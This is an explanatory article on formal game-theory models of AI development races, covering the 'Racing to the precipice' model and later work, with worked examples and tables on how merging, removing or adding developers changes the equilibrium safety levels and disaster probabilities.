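# What formal AI race models predict about merging rival developers into one project

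## Race models and what a merger changes in them

A race model of artificial intelligence (AI) development is a game-theory model in which several developers compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. The developers, usually called teams, may be companies or states. Modellers specify what each team can choose, what it knows, and what it stands to win or lose, then work out what the teams would do if each followed its own interest. They can use such a model to compare a world of many rivals with one in which some or all of the rivals have merged into a single project.

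In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and it sets no limit on the speed of development (Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

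### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams, A and B, are each trying to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Without precautions, A would need ten months and B eleven. A full set of precautions adds six months to either schedule. If both teams take every precaution, A finishes after sixteen months, B would have finished a month later, and nothing goes wrong.

B is a month behind A, but by dropping a third of its precautions it can save two months and finish first, after fifteen. This creates a one-in-three chance that its AI causes a disaster. B may well prefer a two-in-three chance of its own success to the certainty of A's. But A can anticipate this, and if it also drops a third of its precautions, it finishes after fourteen months, ahead of B again. B must then drop more than half of its precautions to win. Neither team has to be reckless or want a disaster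 for this to happen, because each cut is a sensible response to the other team's last one.

Eventually the teams stop cutting precautions. The more precautions B gives up, the less winning is worth to it, until B does better by letting A finish first with the precautions A still has in place. When neither team can gain by changing only its own choice, the two have reached a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. A may win just as it would have at the start, but with a more dangerous AI.

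The base model in this field comes from *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford University) technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, and the paper solves directly for the equilibrium. It describes teams repeatedly cutting safety in response to each other only as an account of how real teams might reach that equilibrium.

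### The quantities in the base model

The *safety level*, *s*, is the amount of precaution a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is also the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster if that team wins. B's plan to drop a third of its precautions gives it a safety level of two thirds. Only the winner's safety level matters for the outcome, because a losing team never switches on its AI.

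*Capability*, written *c*, is how fast a team could build AI with no precautions. In the story, it is the difference between ten months and eleven. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently at random, with every value between 0 and an upper limit *μ* equally likely. When *μ* is low, the teams have similar capabilities, so a small cut in precautions can decide the race. The gaps grow as *μ* rises, and at high values they are often too wide for a less capable team to close by cutting precautions.

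*Enmity*, written *e*, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. A team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who builds the AI as long as it is built safely. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. High enmity can come from hatred, but also from what a team expects to lose if a rival succeeds, such as a firm's whole market or a government's independence. In the story, enmity determines how long B keeps cutting. If B would be nearly as content with A's AI as with its own, it stops early or never starts.

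*Disaster probability*, the model's main output, is the chance, in equilibrium, that development ends in catastrophe. In the base model it is 1 minus the winner's safety level, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn. It also depends on what the teams know when they choose their safety levels, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

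All of this rests on a strong assumption that coming first is what counts. At the signing of the White House accord, Donald Trump said there would be a winner and a loser, adding "probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. By contrast, OpenAI, one of the signatories, favours an industry in which many companies can succeed over a race with a sole winner in *People must remain in control of the future*. Modellers therefore have to choose how surely a small lead wins the race, known as its *decisiveness*, and some later models let it vary.

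Other modellers have also changed what the teams choose and where the danger comes from. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. AI race models add a danger to all the racers that comes from the research itself, as Fudenberg and Koh note of their own model. In it, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while a safety threshold (the state of safety research, say, or the preparedness of institutions) rises at a steady rate. Danger begins once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and a disaster ends the profits of both. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into more capable AI, and a catastrophe at any one laboratory wipes out what all of them stood to gain. Human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) faced the simplest version of the choice,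 which was to develop safely or to develop unsafely and go faster.

In the base model, danger comes only from the winner, so a merger can make the world safer only by making the winner more careful. If every active laboratory is a source of danger, a merger might also help by shutting one of them down.

### Where the recommendation to merge comes from

Merging comes up twice in the 2013 report, in two different roles. In a passage on the number of competitors, Armstrong and colleagues write that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful intervention available for reducing the number of teams. They were ranking only ways to reduce the number of teams, not ways to reduce danger in general, and they allowed that dividing teams could even be useful in very specific situations.

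The other mention comes under the heading of compatible goals, which lists merging into joint projects as a way to lower enmity, along with building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, and agreeing to common aims. A merger can therefore affect the number of teams, the enmity between them, or both. It can also change what the teams know, because people who work together learn how good their former rivals are.

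The advice in both passages rests on comparing a race among more teams with a race among fewer, not on a theorem about mergers. The modeller sets the number of teams, *n*, beforehand, and no teams merge within the model. The paper doesn't address how fast a merged team would be or how its two halves would get along. In the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added a condition to the abstract: the findings point towards safer development "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

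### Three things "merger" can mean

Suppose there is also a third team, C, which would need twelve months with no precautions, and A and B announce that they are merging. The effect on the race depends on what the announcement means in practice, and the models allow at least three interpretations.

The simplest way to model a merger is *removal*, in which a team disappears. A buys B and closes it, and the race continues between A and C, each as fast as before. This reading is closest to the passage on the number of competitors, since the only change is that *n* falls by one. Gan varies the number of laboratories in much the same way. Each laboratory has its own computing power, which the industry loses when that laboratory leaves. In Gan's main version, the industry's total danger at a given common pace stays the same however many laboratories there are. An alternative version assigns each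 laboratory a fixed amount of danger, so removing one also removes its share.

Under *pooling*, the merged team combines what its members had. A and B together might need only nine months, which would put them three months ahead of C, whereas A alone led B by one month. The effect now depends heavily on which teams merge. If B and C pooled instead and cut their time to ten months, they would draw level with A, eliminating its one-month lead. Gan contrasts the separate stocks of computing power in that paper with a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which divides a fixed pool of industry resources among the competitors, so that fewer teams means more resources for each. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues do not cover a pooled team directly, because they assume that every team's capability comes from the same range.

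Merging projects would not necessarily speed up development. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that combining computing power would speed up the project, but that more bureaucracy and less innovation could slow it down. It leaves open which effect would be larger.

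The remaining reading is *payoff-sharing*. A and B both continue, with their own staff and safety levels, but agree to split the gains in the same way whichever of them finishes first, so neither has a reason to undercut the other. In the base model's terms, the enmity between them falls to zero, while C remains as much of a threat as before. This case also lies outside the original formulas, which use a single level of enmity for every pair of teams; Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. If all three teams shared one payoff, the base model could handle it by setting enmity to zero. Gan's benchmark of coordination goes further than payoff-sharing because a single rule sets the same pace for every laboratory to maximise their joint payoff. A milder measure is the windfall clause, a firm's promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI,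 which leaves the firms separate but makes winning worth less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses it with the Armstrong model.

A real merger could mix these readings, and its legal form does little to determine which ones apply. Forethought warns that teams inside a single project might keep racing one another. Two departments with the same owner may still behave like A and B in the story if they compete for the same promotions and chips, and they would then count as two teams in a race model.

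Many current proposals for cooperation are not mergers in any of these senses. A group that includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommends a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Those companies would remain rivals. Armstrong and colleagues describe such agreements as a way for teams to move away from the equilibrium. A team that has signed one could still gain by secretly breaking it, which is why the slowdown proposal relies on verification. A merger that truly joins two teams' interests instead changes the game itself, because neither team can gain by cheating the other.

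### Partial and complete mergers

A merger is *complete* if all teams combine and *partial* if only some do. Nearly every concrete proposal is partial if the field is defined widely enough. The single Western project that Forethought examines would be complete if only Western developers counted, but it leaves China outside. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told his staff that one of three possible endgames was for the main laboratories to merge, or to channel their research through one international consortium that supplies models to the participating nations (*Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, The News, citing The Information). That merger would be complete only if it included every developer capable of finishing first.

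In a partial merger the race continues, and the merged team must still consider its remaining rival when choosing its safety level. That rival can also respond, and it may now face a faster opponent. Going from three teams to two therefore differs from going from two to one, which ends the race. If a team with no rivals still hurries, it must be for a reason other than competition, such as impatience for the benefits of the AI it is building.

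## How the "racing to the precipice" model sets safety levels

In the base model, *n* teams choose their safety levels simultaneously, and the team with the highest score, *c* − *s* (capability minus safety level), builds its AI first. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, where one unit is the time a team saves by dropping all its precautions. In the story of A and B, that time was six months, so A's one-month head start is a capability lead of one sixth. When *μ* is 1, the most capable team possible taking every precaution would only tie with the least capable team possible taking none.

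A team receives a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. Winning is therefore worth *s* on average, and losing is worth (1 − *e*) times the winner's safety level. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that the disaster could be one from which society eventually recovers, provided that it harms every team equally. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

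These payoffs do not depend on when a team finishes. A team with a working AI gets 1 whether it took ten months or sixteen, and speed matters only because it decides who wins.

A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, *ε*, while the others keep theirs becomes slightly more likely to win. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains *es* multiplied by the increase in its chance of winning. But it would sometimes have won anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, so it loses *ε* multiplied by its original chance of winning. The team keeps cutting precautions if the gain is larger and restores some if the loss is larger. In equilibrium the two are equal, unless the team is already taking every precaution. What the teams know about one another changes both the gain and the loss, which is why the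 model has three solutions.

### When no team knows any capability

In the first case, teams do not even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, so they could not tell how quickly they would progress.

Since no team has any information that the others lack, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Shaving off *ε* changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than *ε* behind its best rival. The chance of that is *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals there are. The gain is therefore *ε* × *es*/*μ* and the loss is *ε*/*n*. Setting them equal gives

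*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

All the teams are equally careful, so the danger is the same whichever team wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which falls to zero once *μ* reaches *en*.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% probability of disaster. If both teams start at a safety level of 0.8 and one lowers its level by 0.01, that team's chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. It also loses 0.01 in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, an average loss of 0.005, so it comes out ahead by cutting safety. At a safety level of 0.3, the gain would be only 0.003 against the same loss of 0.005, and the team would do better to add precautions. The gain and loss are equal at 0.5.

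### When each team knows only its own capability

A team can now adjust its safety level to its own capability, *x*, but it still doesn't know how capable its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, reasoning that a team would otherwise do better by destroying some of its own capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later proved this for races between two states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability *x* beats its *n* − 1 rivals with probability (*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that they are all less capable.

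Working out the gain from a cut takes more care, because the rivals' scores lie closer together than their capabilities do. Stronger teams use part of their advantage to take more precautions, which brings their scores down towards those of weaker teams. A small cut therefore overtakes more rivals than it would if everyone were equally careful. Write *s*′ for the amount by which safety rises with each unit of capability. The gain is then

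*ε* × *es*(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻² / [(1 − *s*′)*μ*ⁿ⁻¹],

and the loss is *ε* × (*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Most of the terms cancel when the two are set equal, leaving *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′). A safety level that is a fixed fraction of capability solves this equation:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take the largest risks because they can expect to win only by cutting safety deeply. The upper limit *μ* does not appear in the formula for a single team's safety level, but it still affects the probability of disaster because it determines how capable the winner is likely to be.

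In the example with two teams, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins 60% of the time. If it lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by two percentage points, because its rival's possible scores span only half the range of its possible capabilities. Winning has an expected payoff of 0.3, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.006 to the team's expected payoff. But lower safety also reduces the payoff from winning by 0.01, and since the team wins 60% of the time, this subtracts 0.006.

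To get the disaster probability, Armstrong and colleagues average the danger over all the capabilities that the winner might have. If *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, no team takes every precaution and the result is

1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

At higher values of *μ*, the strongest teams are fully safe, and the disaster probability is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ]. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* equal to 1, the better team has an average capability of two thirds and an average safety of half that, or one third, so the disaster probability is 67%.

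### When every team knows every capability

When capabilities are public, every team knows how its capability compares with the others'. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without letting the second team overtake it, so its safety level depends on *Δ*, its capability lead over that team.

In the earlier example, A needs ten months and B needs eleven, and each needs six more for a full set of precautions. The enmity between them is one half. If A takes half its precautions, it will finish after thirteen months. B can finish just before that with almost two months of precautions, which gives it a safety level just under one third. Winning is then worth nearly one third to B, while letting A win is worth half of A's safety level, or one quarter, so B overtakes A.

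If A keeps only a third of its precautions, which take two months, it will finish after twelve months. To win, B would have to spend less than one month on precautions, a safety level below one sixth. Letting A win is worth half of one third to B, which is also one sixth. B therefore gains nothing by cutting its precautions further, so the cutting stops.

The same reasoning works for any lead. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *Δ* to it. Standing aside is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better only when *es* is greater than *Δ*, and the highest safety level at which the leader is secure is therefore

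*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity between teams can take every precaution and still win. Teams in third place or lower do not affect the leader's safety level, because they would have to cut safety even more than the second team to get ahead.

The runner-up keeps its safety level low even after it has decided to let the leader win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, as luck matters less and less in the race, the runner-up's safety level approaches (1 − *e*) times the leader's. For B this is one sixth, or one month of precautions, so B's schedule is twelve months, the same as A's. B's recklessness does no direct harm, because in the limit A still wins and B's AI is never switched on. But it keeps A from restoring its precautions, since A would lose the race if it slowed down at all.

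The average lead of the best of *n* teams over the second best is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *μ* is below *e*, the disaster probability is therefore

1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)].

For larger values of *μ*, Armstrong and colleagues add (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] to account for leads so large that safety reaches its maximum of 1. In the two-team example, the average lead is one third, so average safety is also one third and the probability of disaster is again 67%. This is an average across races, and the probability in a single race is 90% if the teams' capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, but 20% if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

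It is no accident that the second and third cases both give 67%. Whenever enmity is 1 and *μ* is at most 1, the two formulas reduce to the same expression, 1 − *μ*/(*n* + 1). They separate at higher values of *μ*, as the figures for two teams with an enmity of 1 show:

| *μ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
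| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every column, the danger falls as *μ* rises, because dropping precautions gains a team less when the teams differ widely in skill. When *μ* is near 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that policy could change *μ* much, which depends largely on the technology. They suggested directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

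The race is also bad for the teams. In the example, each team wins half the time and gets nothing from a rival's success, so its expected payoff is half the average safety level. This payoff is 0.25 if nobody knows any capabilities and about 0.17 in the other two cases. If both teams took every precaution, each could expect 0.5. Neither team can secure that payoff alone, because a team that takes every precaution while its rival does not will usually lose.

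### A single team

Armstrong and colleagues plot their results for two teams and for five. Their formulas do not hold for a complete merger, where *n* is 1, because every derivation counts the benefit of overtaking a rival. The extra chance of winning, *ε*/*μ* in the first case, exists only if there is a rival just ahead. In the third case, the safety level depends on a lead over the second team, which does not exist after a complete merger. With an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 0.5, setting *n* to 1 would give meaningless disaster probabilities of 50%, 75% and 75% in the three cases.

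The lone team's safety level has to be derived directly from the payoffs. The team wins whatever it does, so its payoff equals its safety level, *s*. It therefore chooses the maximum, *s* = 1, regardless of its capability or what it knows, and the probability of disaster is zero.

In the model, precautions harm a team only by weakening its position in the race, so a lone team has no reason to skip them. The model leaves out impatient investors and benefits that shrink while the team waits. It also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety if it wants to. The base model therefore assumes that a complete merger is safe rather than deriving it. The formulas still apply to partial mergers, because at least two teams remain.

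In Gan's model, laboratories value later rewards less, so delay lowers their payoff even without competition. When a common rule sets one pace for three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff, they still accept a 4.1% chance of catastrophe in the main calibration, compared with 75% when they race. Gan presents both numbers as illustrations rather than estimates. No pace would be completely safe even if the laboratories were perfectly patient, because having a capable AI in use is dangerous in itself. That danger continues month by month even while research into stronger AI is paused, and safety research reduces it without removing it.

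### Other simplifications

Each team in the base model chooses its safety level once and keeps it until the race is over. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one commenter objected that a laboratory's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. A single choice also rules out restraint that depends on how a rival behaves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and a greater hazard favours slowing down over racing in equilibrium. Restraint is then possible without a merger but not guaranteed, because the equilibrium in which both firms race can survive even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can.

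The base model also has one winner, and the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, the leader's chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1 in score, their formula gives the leader a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 73% chance at 10. The base model is the limit as decisiveness grows without bound. In the first two information cases, more decisiveness always means more danger unless the risk is already zero, so the base model is the most dangerous version of the race. With public capabilities the pattern is less regular, but the limit is still more dangerous than a race decided by luck alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of countries competing to build superintelligence, also makes the winner uncertain, but does so by assuming that the countries don't know how much capability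 they need.

In the base model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But a losing team may also run dangerous tests during the race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. If the two count equally, the disaster probability in the two-team example with no information rises from 50% to 75%. A team with an enmity of 1 benefits from its own caution only when it wins, and even then, its caution now determines only half of overall safety, so it has less reason to be careful.

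The score formula also assumes that dropping the last tenth of a safety programme saves as much time as dropping the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this assumption but call it restrictive, citing earlier work by Trager and others in which the choice of safety level depends on the shape of the trade-off between safety and speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives governments only two options, pausing completely at a safety level of 1 or racing at 0.85, so the chance of catastrophe never exceeds 15%. The base model can produce figures such as 67% partly because it lets teams cut safety to zero. Its percentages are more useful for comparing one race with another than as forecasts.

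Finally, the model assumes that teams differ only in capability, which is drawn at random. Every pair has the same enmity, and a disaster is equally bad for all. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the second assumption and find that a state that especially fears disaster still takes fewer precautions when its rival fears it less. The base model can be used to compare a race among five teams with a race among four, but because it leaves out such differences, it cannot show which two of the five should merge.

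## What happens when there are fewer teams

When a merger simply removes a team, *n* falls by one in the base model, while the enmity, the range of capabilities and the teams' information stay the same. With an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following disaster probabilities:

| Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
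|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls in every column as teams disappear, but the reason depends on what the teams know.

When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', the number of rivals affects only what a team loses by cutting precautions. The loss comes from races it would have won anyway, which are half of all races with two teams but a fifth with five. Suppose every team has a safety level of 0.8 and one considers lowering its level by 0.01. The cut adds half a percentage point to its chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff by 0.004. The extra danger lowers that payoff by 0.002 with five teams and by 0.005 with two, so the team gains from the cut only with five teams.

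When all capabilities are public, removing teams widens the leader's average lead. With a *μ* of 2, its lead over the second team averages one third with five teams and two thirds with two. Most of the extra teams pose no threat to the leader, but each one increases the chance that some team is close behind. The table therefore describes removing a team at random, and closing the fourth-place team would not affect the leader's safety level.

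Removing one team changes the risk of disaster much more when there are few teams than when there are many. If the teams have no information, going from ten teams to nine lowers the probability of disaster from 80% to 78%, while going from three to two lowers it from 33% to zero. The difference arises because safety in that case is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and 1/*n* changes slowly when *n* is large.

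The benefit also depends on *μ*. If *μ* is 0.1, nearly any cut in precautions can decide the race, and going from five teams to two in the no-information case lowers the probability of disaster only from 98% to 95%. Two teams already produce almost the whole effect of competition. Once *μ* reaches 5, even five teams with an enmity of 1 take every precaution, so removing some of them makes the race no safer. Partial mergers of this kind therefore help most at intermediate values of *μ* and do little at low values, where the race is most dangerous.

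### When fewer teams means more danger

The rule has an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Each team then sets its safety level at a fixed fraction of its capability, up to the maximum of 1. Removing rivals raises that fraction, so every remaining team is more careful. But weak teams take the largest risks, and removing rivals also makes a weak winner more likely, because the best of two teams tends to be less capable than the best of five.

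In the table above, the extra caution with fewer teams matters more than the drop in capability. The winner among five teams has an average capability of 1.67 and a safety level of one fifth of that, or 0.33. The winner between two teams has an average capability of 1.33, but its safety level is half of that, or 0.67.

At high values of *μ*, most teams already take every precaution, so having fewer teams adds less caution. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the disaster probability falls from 4.0% with five teams to about 3.1% with either four or three, then rises to 4.7% with two.

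Armstrong and colleagues explain the exception by saying that only weak teams take risks and that a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. The details are slightly more complicated, because winners that skip precautions are rarer with two teams than with five, but they skip more of them. With five teams, any team with a capability below 3 skips some precautions, and such a team wins 24% of the time. With two teams, the cutoff is 1.5, and a team below it wins 14% of the time. On average, these winners cause a disaster one time in three with two teams, compared with one in six with five. The winner takes less than half of the full precautions in 3.5% of two-team races and 0.7% of five-team races.

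At this enmity, the curves for five teams and two teams cross where *μ*³ = 54, or at a *μ* of about 3.8. Two teams are safer than five below that value and less safe above it. Going from three teams to two becomes harmful at a lower *μ*, about 2.7. Greater enmity raises the crossing points. At an enmity of 1, the five-team and two-team curves cross at a *μ* of about 7.3.

The exception is small. At an enmity of 0.5, going from five teams to two can lower the disaster probability by as much as 27 percentage points, when *μ* is near 1.75, but can raise it by at most 1.7 points, when *μ* is near 5.1. The exception rules out a general theorem that fewer teams are safer, but it gives little reason to oppose a merger that otherwise looks helpful.

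The exception would also be hard to exploit by splitting teams up. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it depends on teams not knowing each other's capabilities, so the separated teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the base model, precautions use up only time. Real developers also have to divide scarce resources, such as chips and researchers, between safety and speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. The date AGI arrives therefore matters in this model, unlike in the base model.

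Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms devote less of it to safety and more to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does.

The incentive resembles the one in the base model with no information. A firm with a small share of the industry will probably not be the one that builds AGI, so its safety work will probably never protect anyone. Its spending on speed still improves its chances of building AGI, whatever its rivals do. Dziuda describes the effect as firms trying to outpace one another in an article by UChicago Harris (2026). She and Bueno de Mesquita both work at Harris, the university's public policy school.

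When the total supply of chips and staff is fixed, losing a firm is more like pooling resources than closing a project, because the remaining firms take over its share.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. With fewer firms than this, each firm expects to benefit from the achievement of AGI. With more, firms race even though the achievement of AGI has a negative expected value for them.

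An example with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 60 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, every firm loses 30 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is one in three whichever firm wins. The winner can expect a payoff of 30, because it has a two-thirds chance of gaining 60 and a one-third chance of losing 30. Each of the other firms can expect to lose 10.

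If two equally matched firms race, each has an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 10, so the race is worth 10 to each of them. With four firms, each has a one in four chance of winning, and the race is worth zero. With six, each firm expects to lose 3.3, and all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But each firm stays in the race, because a firm that quits while the other five continue expects to lose 10, since it still faces the danger and has given up its chance of the prize.

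In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda likewise explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The article suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn publicly about the technology while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

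The critical size in the example is four, but it depends heavily on the payoffs. If each firm lost 60 from doom instead of 30, the critical size would fall to two. The example also keeps the risk of doom constant for simplicity. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms also means a higher risk of doom, which makes the race worth even less to each firm. Whether there are already too many leading AI developers by this standard depends on how large a loss they expect from a catastrophe and how likely they think it is.

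*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result about when to deploy an AI. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting, so even an enormous catastrophe does not deter anyone. The risk does not cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger to itself by slowing down, and a high enough risk therefore rules out perpetual racing.

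### When more resources make firms safer

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also lowers the risk that AGI causes doom when the number of firms is below the critical size, but raises that risk when the number is above it.

One explanation is that the effect of extra resources depends on what the continuing race is worth to a firm that doesn't win today. In the example with two firms, it is worth 10 to each. Extra resources bring that payoff closer, so each firm has less reason to gamble on an immediate win and can put more into safety. With six firms, the continuing race has a negative value. Extra resources bring the expected loss closer, so winning becomes more urgent. With four firms, the race is worth nothing whenever it ends, so ending it sooner does not change how a firm divides its resources.

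Restricting access to chips to slow AI development would delay AGI in any market, but in a market with few firms it could also make the eventual AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. A subsidy that would otherwise be harmful could therefore help if a merger first takes the industry below its critical size.

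### Adding a cautious developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but so can regulating resources, ways for firms to commit themselves to caution, and the entry of a cautious public developer, which increases the number of developers. According to the UChicago Harris article, a government project that put safety before speed could provide a safer route to AGI and also encourage private firms to be more careful.

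The argument depends on how firms respond to a careful rival. According to the article, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

The base model contains a similar effect. In the earlier example of two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, the disaster probability is 50%. Suppose A commits to taking every precaution. If B chooses a safety level of *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so its expected payoff is *s* − *s*³/2. B maximizes this payoff by choosing a safety level of about 0.82. It still wins two thirds of the time, but the disaster probability falls to 12%.

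A also benefits, even though it wins less often. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its AI is now completely safe whenever it wins. But the commitment has to be binding, because once B has settled on 0.82, A could raise its payoff to about 0.43 by secretly lowering its safety level to 0.7.

Adding a new cautious team does much less. Suppose A and B race as before, and a public project joins them with full precautions and a capability from the same range. A and B now choose safety levels of about 0.48, slightly lower than before. The public project wins fewer than 4% of the races, and the disaster probability stays at 50%. A and B still have to beat each other, so a third team that almost always finishes behind them gives them no reason to slow down.

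Similarly, if one of three ordinary teams becomes fully cautious, the disaster probability falls from 67% to 50%, almost exactly as it would if that team closed. To do more than this in the base model, a cautious public project would have to be fast enough to win often despite its precautions. The case for public entry is therefore strongest where the government can build a serious competitor. A small project would change little, even with excellent safety standards.

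### How safe habits spread

The results so far assume that developers work out their best response to one another. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that players follow simple strategies and tend to copy others who are doing well. The modeller then calculates which strategies become common. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply this approach to an AI race, first between two teams and then among any number.

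In the version with many teams, developers from a population of 100 race in groups of *N*. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others are conditionally safe: they begin safely but turn unsafe once anyone in their group has acted unsafely. Precautions cost money and take time. An unsafe team moves *v* times as fast as a safe one but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

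Han and colleagues find that the results depend on how far away the prize is. If it is close, its value outweighs anything the teams earn along the way. A group in which everyone is safe then does better than one in which everyone is unsafe as long as the probability of a setback exceeds

1 − 1/*v*.

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, this threshold is one third. The number of teams doesn't affect it, because a larger group splits the prize into smaller shares whether its members are safe or unsafe.

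But safe strategies do not spread as soon as they are better for the group. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if everyone else in its group is safe too, since a single unsafe team will overtake all the safe ones. An unsafe team gets a share in any group, and it gets the whole prize if the others are all safe. Taking every possible mix of strategies into account, Han and colleagues find that safe strategies have the advantage only if the probability of a setback exceeds

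1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *v*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

With the same speed advantage, this second threshold is 78% for two teams, 88% for three, 92% for four and 94% for five. At any probability between one third and this threshold, the group would be better off acting safely, but imitation leads it to act unsafely. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

A merger can take a race out of this zone only under fairly narrow conditions. If the probability of a setback is 85%, going from three teams to two is enough to make safe behaviour the norm. If it is 60%, unsafe behaviour has the advantage whether there are two teams or five, so no partial merger would change the norm. As in the base model with no information, removing a team has the largest effect when few are left. The threshold for safe behaviour falls by ten percentage points between three teams and two, but by only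 two points between five teams and four.

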